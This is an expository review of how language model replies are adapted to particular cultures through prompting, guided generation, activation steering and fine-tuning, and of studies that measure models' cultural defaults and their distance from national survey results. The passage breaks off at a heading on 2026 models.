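# Adapting language model replies to a culture: what prompting, guided generation and fine-tuning on annotated data achieve

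## What it means to fit a reply to a culture

Cultural fit is how well a reply suits the knowledge, norms, values and manner of expression of its intended readers. A large language model generates text by following patterns in its training data, much of which is in English and comes from Western sources. Models therefore tend to follow the habits of a few cultures, and a correct, fluent reply can still suit its reader badly. Developers and users try to improve cultural fit in three main ways: describing the culture in the prompt, guiding the model while it generates, or training it further on data annotated for culture.

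Suppose an employee asks an assistant, in English, for a short message declining a dinner invitation from a Japanese manager. An American-style draft might open with "Hi Kenji", explain that the sender has basketball tickets that night, and close with "Thanks for understanding!" The draft is grammatical, but if the invitation comes in December, the dinner may well be a *bōnenkai*, a Japanese workplace's year-end party, and a draft that treats it as a private meal is factually wrong.

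The draft may also break norms about how to refuse. In *The Development of Pragmatic Competence by Japanese Learners of English*, Takahashi and Beebe gave 80 people twelve written situations that called for a refusal. Twenty were Japanese speakers answering in Japanese, and twenty were Americans answering in English. When turning down a boss's party, the Americans typically began with something positive, then expressed regret, then gave an excuse. The Japanese speakers began with a positive remark or an apology, then gave an excuse, and sometimes apologised at the end. Japanese excuses also tend to be much less specific, so the draft's basketball tickets may be too specific an excuse. These groups were small and date from the 1980s, so the pattern only hints at how people refuse in offices today.

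Fitting a reply to a culture also involves tone. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 translate five workplace e-mails into Japanese, including one declining a work event outside office hours. When told only to translate, the model kept the first names and just added a polite suffix such as *-san*, although Japanese business etiquette calls for the family name and a job title.

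Finally, there are values, meaning what people rank as important. The draft is written as if an evening belongs to the employee and a basketball game is reason enough. A manager who regards the dinner as part of the working relationship may rank things differently. Country is also not the only thing that matters, since "Hi Kenji" might be fine between two friends in Tokyo. The taxonomy in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024) lists relationship, social setting and communicative goal as elements of culture alongside knowledge, values, norms and style.

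Multiple-choice questions could reveal a mismatch in values or a lack of cultural knowledge, but they would not show how a model writes. The World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey that researchers often use as the human reference for a country, asks people about such things as the importance of work, family and leisure. If a model's answers differ greatly from those of Japanese respondents, that suggests a mismatch in values. A multiple-choice quiz could also show that a model doesn't know about the *bōnenkai* or the rule about job titles. But as Tenzer and colleagues point out, a model might endorse hierarchy in a questionnaire and still produce a blunt e-mail. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), which itself relies on survey items, also acknowledges that a smaller distance from a country's survey answers need not mean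 appropriate behaviour in open-ended writing.

### How a model produces text, and where each method acts

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it takes all the tokens so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all tokens j in the vocabulary.

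The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. If the only likely tokens after "Dear" are "Kenji", with a logit of 3, and "Mr", with a logit of 2, then "Kenji" has a probability of about 73% and "Mr" about 27%.

A language model turns incoming tokens into logits through many layers of computation. The output of each layer is a long list of numbers, called activations, which depend on the text and become the input to the next layer. How each layer transforms its input is determined by the model's weights, which often number in the billions. The weights are set during training and don't change in ordinary use.

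Cultural prompting means naming or describing a culture in the model's instructions. The employee might add that the reader is a Japanese manager, or paste in a paragraph on business etiquette. A persona prompt goes further and tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an older resident of Osaka. The weights stay the same, but the extra words change the activations and therefore the logits. The logit for "Mr" may then become higher than the one for "Kenji" without anyone editing the logits directly.

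Guided generation also leaves the weights fixed, but it changes how the model produces its output. One method adjusts the logits. In the example, adding 2 to the logit of "Mr" reverses the odds, giving "Mr" a probability of 73%. Practical systems compute such adjustments from a second prompt or a second model instead of choosing them by hand for each word. Others have the model write several complete messages and keep the one that scores highest for cultural fit. Activation steering adds a fixed vector *v*, scaled by a strength α, to the activations *h* at a chosen layer, so that the model continues from *h* + α*v*.

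Software documentation often uses "guided generation" in a different sense, to mean forcing output into a format such as JSON, a notation for structured data. The program changes the same logits, but does so to rule out every token that would break the format. This guarantees only the format of the output, so a valid JSON file can still contain "Hi Kenji".

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training, in this case on culturally annotated data. These are examples to which people or a model have added cultural information, such as preference judgements, descriptions of norms or tags. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. To save computing power, many developers freeze the original weights and train only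 a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

| Method | What it changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural prompting | The input text | Text in and text out, as in any chat window |
| Guided generation through scores | The choice among possible tokens or complete replies | Token scores; for choosing among complete replies, only their text and a separate scorer |
| Activation steering | The activations during generation | The inside of the running model, which for outsiders usually means a model with downloadable weights |
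| Fine-tuning | The weights, or an adapter added to them | A training run, on one's own machines or through a provider's service, and suitable data |

Researchers have studied some of these methods more than others. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 375 papers on culture in natural language processing (NLP), the field of computing that deals with human language. It counted over 70 that contributed a new system based on prompting, and found that SFT was by far the most common training approach. Its classification has no heading for guided generation, and it describes work on models' internals as underexplored.

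### Country as a stand-in for culture

All of these methods need a way to specify the target culture, and the most common is to name a country. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, found that 36% of the 57 papers they examined from 2022 to 2024 defined cultural boundaries by nationality. Using countries is convenient because the big values surveys report results by country, a country's name fits into a prompt, and annotators can say where they grew up. A more principled reason is that schools, media and political institutions have long followed national borders, so values might be expected to follow them too.

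A country is a good stand-in for a culture if its residents resemble one another and differ from people elsewhere. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that used the framework of Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. About 80% of the variation in cultural values lay within countries and only about 20% between them. The standard deviation among individuals within a country is therefore roughly twice the standard deviation among national averages. Knowing that a manager is Japanese tells you rather little about that manager's personal values.

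Defenders of national culture reply that culture is collective by definition, so variation among individuals does not count against it. *On "Nationology"* uses WVS data to argue that people's values cluster around a national centre, which also influences subcultures. The two findings are compatible because national averages can differ reliably while predicting individuals badly. Country is therefore a reasonable unit for comparing a model with a population but a poor one for guessing what a given reader wants. Both findings also concern values reported in questionnaires. Forms of address in business letters may well be more uniform within Japan than opinions are, but neither dataset shows whether this is so.

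A national picture can mislead about attitudes to the dinner itself. Younger Japanese staff may be keener to attend than older staff, the reverse of what a stereotype might suggest, so a manager of 55 may be relieved by the refusal. The nippon.com article *Nominication* reports a 2024 survey in which 68.8% of employees in their twenties wanted to attend a year-end party, against 40.3% of those in their fifties. Jiji Press' *Many Young Workers Positive about Yr-End Parties with Colleagues* (2025) reports a smaller gap in the same direction for workers in the Tokyo area, 73.6% against 60.0%.

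Country labels also hide regions, minorities and migrants. The Japanese manager, for example, may have spent twenty years in Chicago and sign e-mails with a first name. Colonial powers drew many borders with little regard for the people living there; Taras and colleagues cite Nigeria, which Britain created in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. Some test sets use even broader labels. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises one that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label.

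The language of a request doesn't reliably show which culture the reply should fit. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) observes that a question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. In the dinner invitation example, going by language would lead to the wrong culture, since the employee writes in English and the reader is Japanese.

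### Knowing, answering as a member, and serving a reader

Studies of "cultural alignment" often do not distinguish between three aims for a model: knowing about a culture, answering questions as its members would, and serving a reader from that culture well. A model can achieve one of these without the others. Chakraborty and colleagues distinguish nine cultural capabilities in the literature, including cultural knowledge, prediction of survey answers and competence in language use. Of the papers that try to improve a system, 82% target exactly one capability, although a gain in one does not automatically carry over to another.

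Even in a simple task, models can often infer a user's culture without applying it in their replies. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, built conversations that contain clues to the user's country, such as a local shop or the format of a phone number. Each ends with a question about a picture, such as what temperature it shows, which should be answered in that country's units. When asked, the best model in each of four model families could name the country about 80% of the time from one clue and almost always from two. They chose the right units much less often. Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering largely closed this gap for the bigger models, but not for the smaller ones. Units are an easy case because convention fixes them in each country, while a polite refusal has no single correct wording.

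Answering as a member of a culture is different again. SoraNews24's *Japan's workplace drinking party communication is unnecessary, says majority of workers* (2024) describes a 2024 survey by the insurer Nippon Life in which 56.4% of respondents called drinking with colleagues to build relationships unnecessary. A model that imitates the typical respondent should therefore choose "unnecessary", and it would score perfectly when compared with the survey. But expressing the same opinion in a message to the manager would be a blunder, and quite possibly one that no Japanese employee would make.

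Serving a reader also requires judging when not to adapt to their culture. Zhou and colleagues separate the ability to adapt from the ability to tell when adaptation is appropriate. Some people, for example, want software to understand their dialect but not to write in it. Elaborate deference might come across as a caricature to the manager who signs as "Ken".

### General response quality

A reply can fit its reader's culture and still be a bad reply. General response quality consists of correctness, helpfulness, fluency and variety. A widely used standard, which *AlignCultura* (2026) applies to cultural questions, is that replies should be helpful, harmless and honest. This standard partly covers correctness, because honesty includes factual accuracy, but it leaves out fluency and variety.

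For the dinner message, correctness means naming the right evening and not inventing a sick relative. Helpfulness means the employee can send the message and the manager will understand that the answer is no. Fluency means the sentences are grammatical and natural. Variety can only be judged across many replies. If a thousand employees all receive the same apology about a prior engagement, each message may fit its reader, but the set is monotonous.

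These qualities can improve or worsen independently of cultural fit. A better translation model may write smoother Japanese but still keep the first name. A model adapted to sound more Japanese may soften the refusal so much that the manager still reserves a seat, or add an irrelevant remark about cherry blossom. In *Translating Across Cultures*, Singh, Patidar and Vig (2024) faced this problem when they had models rewrite dialogue from the American sitcom *Friends* for an Indian audience. They counted how many American references each model replaced, but a high count did not show that the replacements were good, so they rated localisation separately from naturalness, offensiveness, stereotyping and preservation of the original meaning.

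The methods can cause such side effects. Fine-tuning for polite refusals changes weights that the model also uses for arithmetic, and a steering vector affects every sentence, including those where culture is irrelevant. Researchers check for this damage with retention tests, which measure abilities unrelated to culture, such as mathematics or factual recall, before and after the adaptation.

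## How models answer when no culture is specified

People often don't tell an assistant which culture its reply should fit. Studies of how unadapted models answer in such cases provide the baseline for judging a cultural prompt, a steering vector or a training run.

### Which countries models write about

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked eight models 1,320 open questions in 24 languages. The questions covered 66 subjects, from family values to film industries. None specified a location, and the prompt told the model to be brief and choose a place itself. The models included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2, none of which is among today's strongest. Another model then listed the countries in each answer, and was 98% accurate on the 264 answers the researchers checked by hand.

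The language of the prompt had the largest effect. Countries where that language is official made up 43% of answers from Cohere's Command R and 78% from GPT-4o-mini, with the other six models in between. The share also varied by language, from 83% in Assamese to 36% in Russian and 31% in English. Models named a wider range of countries in languages with more text on the web.

When models went beyond these countries, they chose Japan most often, naming it as a foreign example about 13,300 times, against 9,500 for the United States and 3,900 for India. (The American figure leaves out English prompts, but Japan would still lead if they were included.) Five of the eight models named Japan more often than the United States, two did the reverse, and Gemini 2.5 Flash named them equally often. Even in English, Japan appeared in roughly 27% of answers and the United States in 19%. But nearly half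 of the foreign mentions of Japan came from prompts in English, Chinese and Russian, while more than 10,000 answers in Hausa contained only 30.

This may not conflict with the common finding that models favour the West, because the prompt lets the model pick an example. A person asked to describe any country's tea customs might well pick Japan too, without assuming that the listener is Japanese.

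The same study used only English prompts to compare eight pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. The study measured normalised entropy, which is 1 if a model names its countries equally often and close to 0 if it nearly always names the same one. Entropy fell after instruction tuning in seven of the eight pairs, for example from 0.78 to 0.66 in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the tuned models named more countries than before, but a larger share of their answers named the United States or Japan.

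The OLMo models show where in training this happens, because their developers release the intermediate versions. In OLMo 2 7B, entropy dropped from 0.84 to 0.63 with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and was 0.64 after the remaining training. In the 32B version, the remaining training reversed about half of the drop. Base and tuned models respond differently to prompts of any kind, so part of the change may be unrelated to culture.

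### Questions that name no place

A more realistic test is a question whose answer depends on the country, with no invitation to choose one. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, asked 32 models 44 such questions in 12 languages, including when the tax year ends and what the emergency phone number is. They collected correct answers for 49 places and measured how far replies in languages other than English leaned towards the American answer:

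US bias = (share of replies that contain the American answer) − (share of correct local answers that happen to match it)

The second term is needed because some countries share rules with the United States. The legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers 21 in Indonesian may be right. The American answer appeared in 50% of replies on average, compared with an expected 26%, which gives a bias of 24 percentage points. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

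In most of these cases the reply still contained a local answer. About 17.5% of replies gave a correct local answer and added the American one. Another 8.7% picked the one local option that matches the American answer, such as 911 as the emergency number for a question in Spanish, which works in Mexico but not in Spain. Only 6.5% replaced the local answer with the American one. Adding an American answer can be reasonable, since someone who writes in Korean may live in Los Angeles. Answering a French question about "the constitution" with the date of the American one is harder to defend.

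Instruction tuning also increased the bias toward the United States. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that tuned models list more possible answers per question, and that US bias grew most in the models that added the most answers (r = 0.95). They suggest that tuning encourages models to cover several possibilities, and that when models do so, they usually add the United States. But tuning also reduced the dominance of large countries over small ones that share the same language.

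Newer models show a similar default when rating norms. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate how acceptable 150 everyday behaviours are, first for each of 90 named societies and then with no society named. For three of the four models, the ratings with no society named were closest to the model's own ratings for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States came second. But when the researchers compared these default ratings with survey answers from people in each society, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th. The default therefore resembles the models' ratings for the United States more than it resembles Americans' own answers. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) also reports an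 Anglophone default in models' internal activations.

### How tone changes with language

Cultural fit includes the manner of replies as well as facts and norms. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) examines manner in a sample of 309,815 real conversations in which users asked for something subjective, such as advice or feedback. The sample has roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in its replies. A statistical technique then grouped values that tend to occur together into four axes: deference against caution, warmth against rigour, depth against brevity, and candour against execution (a polished and confident result).

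Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, with more polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas. It leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could therefore get different impressions of how good it is.

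Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, but speakers of different languages may still differ in ways that these controls miss. The four axes capture only 15% of the variation between conversations. A Claude model assigned the labels, and it may label the same tone differently in different languages. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Anthropic tested for this with 800 translated conversations and could not fully rule it out.

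Unlike a study of real conversations, an experiment can ask the same question in each language. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) did this with general requests for advice, and the answers differed culturally between languages, as rated by a model. Neither study shows whether the differences suit the readers. Extra warmth in Hindi might be good manners, or it might deprive Hindi speakers of useful criticism. Anthropic leaves open what causes the variation and how much of it is desirable.

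### What the training data contain

One possible cause is the data. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag 5.6 million examples from ten datasets for cultural content. They counted facts, customs, values, social interaction and stereotypes as cultural content.

| Dataset | Stage of training | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining, on web text | 65% |
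| Dolci Instruct | SFT, on instructions | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 0.76% |

Much of the drop comes from a change in subject matter. Mathematics makes up about 42% of the tagged instruction data and 89% of the reasoning data, and an algebra problem rarely involves culture. But the share also fell within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it fell from 88% in the web text to 49% in the instruction data and 36% in the preference data.

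Some of this decline may be an artefact of the method. The researchers tagged whole documents in the pretraining data but only the users' prompts in the later datasets, and a long web page is more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request. They also sampled the web text almost evenly across 80 languages, so English made up a much smaller share of the sample than it does of the web. The four datasets also do not all come from the training of one model.

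The tags are uncertain. Three native speakers per language labelled a sample, and the researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For culture, alpha ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. There were seven labels, so two annotators who both saw culture in a prompt but disagreed about its kind counted as disagreeing. Tagging errors could easily account for the difference between 12% and 18%, but hardly for the one between 65% and 0.76%.

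The audit also does not explain the preference for Japan. India is the most common location in the cultural examples of both CulturaX and Dolci, the instruction data for the OLMo 3 models. Yet Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that the OLMo models shifted towards the United States and Japan during SFT. Evidently, how often a model chooses a country does not depend only on how often that country appears in users' prompts. The replies in the training data may matter more, but the audit did not tag them.

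### Unused or missing knowledge

A model's replies may fit a culture poorly for two main reasons, which call for different remedies. The model may have the relevant knowledge but not use it by default, in which case a prompt or guidance during generation should be enough. Or it may lack the knowledge, because it never learned it or lost it in later training, in which case it needs new data.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) shows that models do not always use the cultural knowledge they have. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, but it correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The researchers then gave seven models questions in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali with two options, often one American and one local. Models did much better when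 an English version of the question began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" than when only the language hinted at the culture. The gap was 35 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the larger Gemma 2 27B. Even a single local word, such as the name of a dish, removed most of this gap. These questions were easy, however. A model told that the user lives in Russia only has to recognise that Sergey is a more likely name there than George, which takes far less knowledge than writing a tactful refusal.

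Low scores in a local language can also hide knowledge. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models in 13 languages on questions about local culture and on questions that have nothing to do with culture, both in the local language and in English. They estimated each model's ability θ on a common scale and calculated:

knowledge gap = (θ local − θ English, on cultural questions) − (θ local − θ English, on other questions)

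For Telugu and Nepali, the average difference from English was −0.27 on cultural questions and −1.22 on other questions, so the knowledge gap was +0.95. Models did slightly worse on cultural questions in these languages than in English, but the drop was much smaller than their general weakness in the languages would suggest. The gap was positive in 98% of combinations of model and language. The calculation assumes that translating a question doesn't change its difficulty. If an English translation loses a helpful local term, the method overstates the advantage of the local language.

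There is also evidence that models lack knowledge. In *WikiOriginQA* (2026), exact matching marked GPT-5 wrong on 79 of 108 questions built from Japanese sources, and a manual check confirmed most of these errors. Eriksson and colleagues found that models' estimates differed between societies less than half as much as the survey results did, even though the prompt named each society. Sahu and colleagues argue that work on prompting and steering too readily assumes that models already have the knowledge. Their own attempts to restore it through training had mixed results.

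The two explanations predict different results when researchers intervene:

| Intervention | If the knowledge is unused | If the knowledge is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Name the country in the prompt | Large gain | Little gain, or stereotypes |
| Add the relevant facts to the prompt | Little further gain | Large further gain |
| Steer the activations towards the culture | Large gain | Little gain |
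| Fine-tune on some topics | Gains extend to other topics | Gains stay close to the topics in the data |

Training can teach a model to use what it already knows, so successful training alone doesn't show that the knowledge was missing. If later training erased the knowledge, a base model should do better than its tuned version when both receive the same hint about the country. The comparisons of base and tuned models above don't test this, because they measure which country a model chooses or assumes when the prompt doesn't name one.

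A model's replies alone don't show which explanation is right, because both can produce the same reply. A model may open a message to a Japanese manager with "Hi Kenji" because it doesn't know the convention or because it follows American habits unless told otherwise. Audits of the training data don't show which is right either, because they don't measure what the model retained. Sahu and colleagues say they do not know how much cultural knowledge models forget in the later stages of training.

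Even when a model answers a direct question wrongly, it may have stored the fact and failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as GPT-5 have stored 95–98% of the general facts it tested but fail to recall 26–34% of them directly. Letting the models reason first cut the failures to 11–12%. Cultural facts may differ, but some of GPT-5's errors on the Japanese questions could be failures of recall. Eriksson and colleagues likewise say that their data cannot distinguish a lack of knowledge from a prompt that fails to bring it out. A correct answer to a prompt that only names the country is therefore more informative than a wrong one, unless the model could easily have guessed it.

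## Prompting tested against national surveys

Naming the reader's country in the prompt is the easiest way to adapt a model. Many researchers have tested this method against national surveys, in which large samples of people in many countries answer the same questions.

### How the comparison works

A researcher picks survey questions and has the model answer each one twice, first as an unspecified person and then as a person from the target country. Questions use different scales, so the researcher standardises each answer by subtracting the average of all respondents and dividing by their standard deviation. Some studies then combine the standardised answers into a few scores. Survey distance is the gap between the model's scores *m* and the country's average scores *c*, often calculated as a straight line:

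d = √( Σ (m(i) − c(i))² ), with the sum running over the scores i.

The cultural prompt has helped if *d* is smaller with it than without it. The numbers in this example are invented. Both questions use a scale from 1 to 10, so there is no need to standardise.

| | Importance of religion | Acceptance of divorce | Distance from the country's people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in country A | 8 | 3 | |
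| Model, no country named | 2 | 8 | 7.8 |
| Model, told it is from A | 7 | 5 | 2.2 |
| People in country B | 3 | 7 | |
| Model, no country named | 2 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Model, told it is from B | 5 | 6 | 2.2 |

The prompt removes most of the gap between the model's answers and the survey results for country A. For country B, it moves both answers in the right direction but too far, leaving the model further from the survey results than it was without the prompt.

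### The first large test

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, applied this design to five OpenAI models and 107 countries and territories. They took ten questions from the WVS and its European counterpart, on subjects such as trust, God, abortion and national pride. For Thailand, the prompt began "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand responding ...". The version without a country left out the birthplace and residence. Both told the model to give only its answer. They averaged the results over ten wordings, such as "typical person" instead of "average human being", except for GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew too early for this.

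The ten answers give each country and each model a position on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which social scientists use to compare societies. One axis runs from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The two axes explain only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so two countries can be close on the map and still differ on particular questions.

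| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries where naming helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 units from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. Naming Jordan reduced the distance to 0.36, but naming Finland increased it to 2.43, so the answers must have moved by at least 2.2 units from a default that already fitted Finland closely. Naming Taiwan also increased the distance, from 2.40 to 3.94, even though the default fit was already poor.

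### Answers that change with the wording

Tao and colleagues saw no systematic pattern across their ten wordings, but these differed only in a few synonyms. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, changed the format. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions, and either reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

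The answer options also affect which preferences a model expresses. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, using questions that forced it to choose. Khan and colleagues found unequal preferences with a forced choice too, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, placed twelve mostly small models on the same cultural map without naming a country, using a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. With the neutral tone, all ten models that answered every question landed on the self-expression side, as OpenAI's models had. Their exact positions were less reliable, since a change of tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units but Qwen2.5 3B by only 0.1. The other two models had no position because one refused the questions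 about homosexuality and abortion and the other refused the one about national pride.

Researchers can answer this objection in several ways. Nguyen and Ahmad compared different models, whereas a test of cultural prompting compares the same model's answers with and without a country in the prompt. If a friendly tone shifts both sets of answers equally, the shift cancels out, though the two shifts may not be equal. Researchers can also average over many wordings, or ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option instead of asking for a single answer. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) uses percentages, partly because another team had found correlations above 0.96 between such percentages before and after rewording. However, the correlation could also be high if rewording shifted all the answers together.

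Khan and colleagues say their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. A change of wording is unlikely to explain the drop for Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36. But it could easily explain why GPT-4o ended up 0.08 units closer than GPT-4 on average, so differences this small are a poor basis for ranking models.

### Prompts that move a model too little or too far

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used a different survey, whose 24 questions measure Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. They told eight models "You are an average person from Japan answering a survey question", or named China, France, India, Iran or the United States instead. Each model completed the survey 50 times per country. For each country, the researchers added up the absolute differences between the model's score and the human score on the six dimensions.

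The total distance over all six countries fell for seven of the eight models, by amounts ranging from 4% for GPT-4.1 to 25% for Mistral Large. For Llama 3.1, it rose from 699 to 962, an increase of 38%. (The paper gives 27% for Llama because it divides by the total after prompting.)

| Country | Total distance of the eight models, no country named | Country named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,276 | 991 | −22% |
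| Japan | 1,675 | 1,355 | −19% |
| China | 1,677 | 1,388 | −17% |
| United States | 1,028 | 892 | −13% |
| Iran | 1,129 | 1,169 | +4% |
| France | 1,310 | 1,489 | +14% |

Prompting brought the replies for Japan and China closer to the survey results, but those replies had started out the furthest away and remained far off. When told to answer as a French person, every model gave answers closer to the United States' results than to France's.

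Llama 3.1 had the smallest total distance before prompting, but this may not mean that it represented the six countries best. Its scores were fairly moderate, and a model near the middle of every scale is never very far from any country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle on nearly all of its six dimensions, and concluded that distance from the human scores is not a sufficient measure. Luther and Brown also centred the models' scores on 50 for each dimension, so each model's distance depends partly on which other models they tested.

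Luther and Brown think that GPT-5 had the opposite problem and moved too far when told to answer as a Japanese person. Its score for acceptance of hierarchy rose from 14 to 84, and its score for indulgence, or freedom to enjoy life, fell from 84 to −11. Yet its total distance from Japan's scores barely changed, from 255 to 253.

Personas can also exaggerate differences that are small among people. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 10,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to save. They assigned the models opposing personas, such as old and young or Western and Eastern, and measured how far apart each pair was on nine preferences. In the original experiment with humans, conservatives and progressives gave similar answers, but conservative and progressive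 personas differed strongly in all three models. With a progressive persona, GPT-4o reversed its usual preference for saving people of higher social status. GPT-4o exaggerated mainly political differences, while the two older models exaggerated the differences between most personas.

This doesn't show that cultural prompts usually go too far, because the dilemmas are unlike survey questions, the models are old and the largest effect was political. Other studies find the reverse. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, newer models' answers differed far less between societies than people's did. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B's answers for named countries consistently fell short of those countries' positions on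 the cultural map. Survey distance doesn't show whether a model falls short or goes too far, so studies should also report the direction of the error. This matters because a stronger prompt may help a model that falls short but would make the error larger in one that already goes too far.

### Optimised and learned prompts

Software can search for a better prompt than Tao and colleagues'. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* reports a search with DSPy, a program that optimises prompts. A separate language model, the proposer, writes alternative instructions. The target model answers the ten map questions for a set of countries under each instruction, and DSPy keeps the instructions with the smallest average distance. Its COPRO optimiser repeatedly rewrites the best instruction so far, while MIPROv2 searches more widely and can add worked examples.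 The researchers optimised on 80% of the countries, tested on the other 20%, and repeated this until every country had been in the test set.

The table compares average distances for the hand-written prompt "You are a citizen of X" with those for the best overall setup, MIPROv2 with GPT-OSS 120B as the proposer.

| Target model | No country named | Hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
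| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The optimised prompt did better than the hand-written one on four of the five models and worse on Llama 3.3. The other three setups, which used either COPRO or a proposer with only one billion parameters, or both, clearly beat the hand-written prompt only on Llama 4. The prompts were optimised and tested on the same ten questions but on different countries, so the results show that an optimised prompt can carry over to new countries, but not whether it would work for new questions.

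Khan and colleagues also tried MIPROv2, but drew a more pessimistic conclusion. With a hand-written prompt, the average distance between models and people was 6.1 times the average distance between people from different countries. Optimising the prompt reduced this ratio to 1.9, so people from another country were still a better guide than the models. This comparison may be too harsh, because the models chose one option per question, whereas a national result summarises many people. Most variation in values lies within countries, so a single German can also be further from the German average than the French average is.

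A soft prompt is closer to training than an ordinary prompt is. A model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. To make a soft prompt, a developer optimises such lists directly and inserts them into the model's input. The lists need not correspond to real words. The model's weights stay frozen, as in ordinary prompting, but the developer needs data to optimise on and access to the model's numerical inputs, as in training.

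Feng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Whispers of Many Shores*, describe an earlier method that tuned soft prompts to survey data. It used differential evolution, which creates many variants, keeps the better ones and combines them, so it needs only a score for each variant. Their own system sends a request to several cultural "experts", each a model with its own soft prompt, and combines their replies. They report that alignment rose from 0.21 to 0.82, but they define alignment as the share of chosen experts whose culture the system rates as relevant to the request, so these figures do not measure distance from survey answers. Other developers fine-tune a model's weights on survey answers.

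### Models released in 2026

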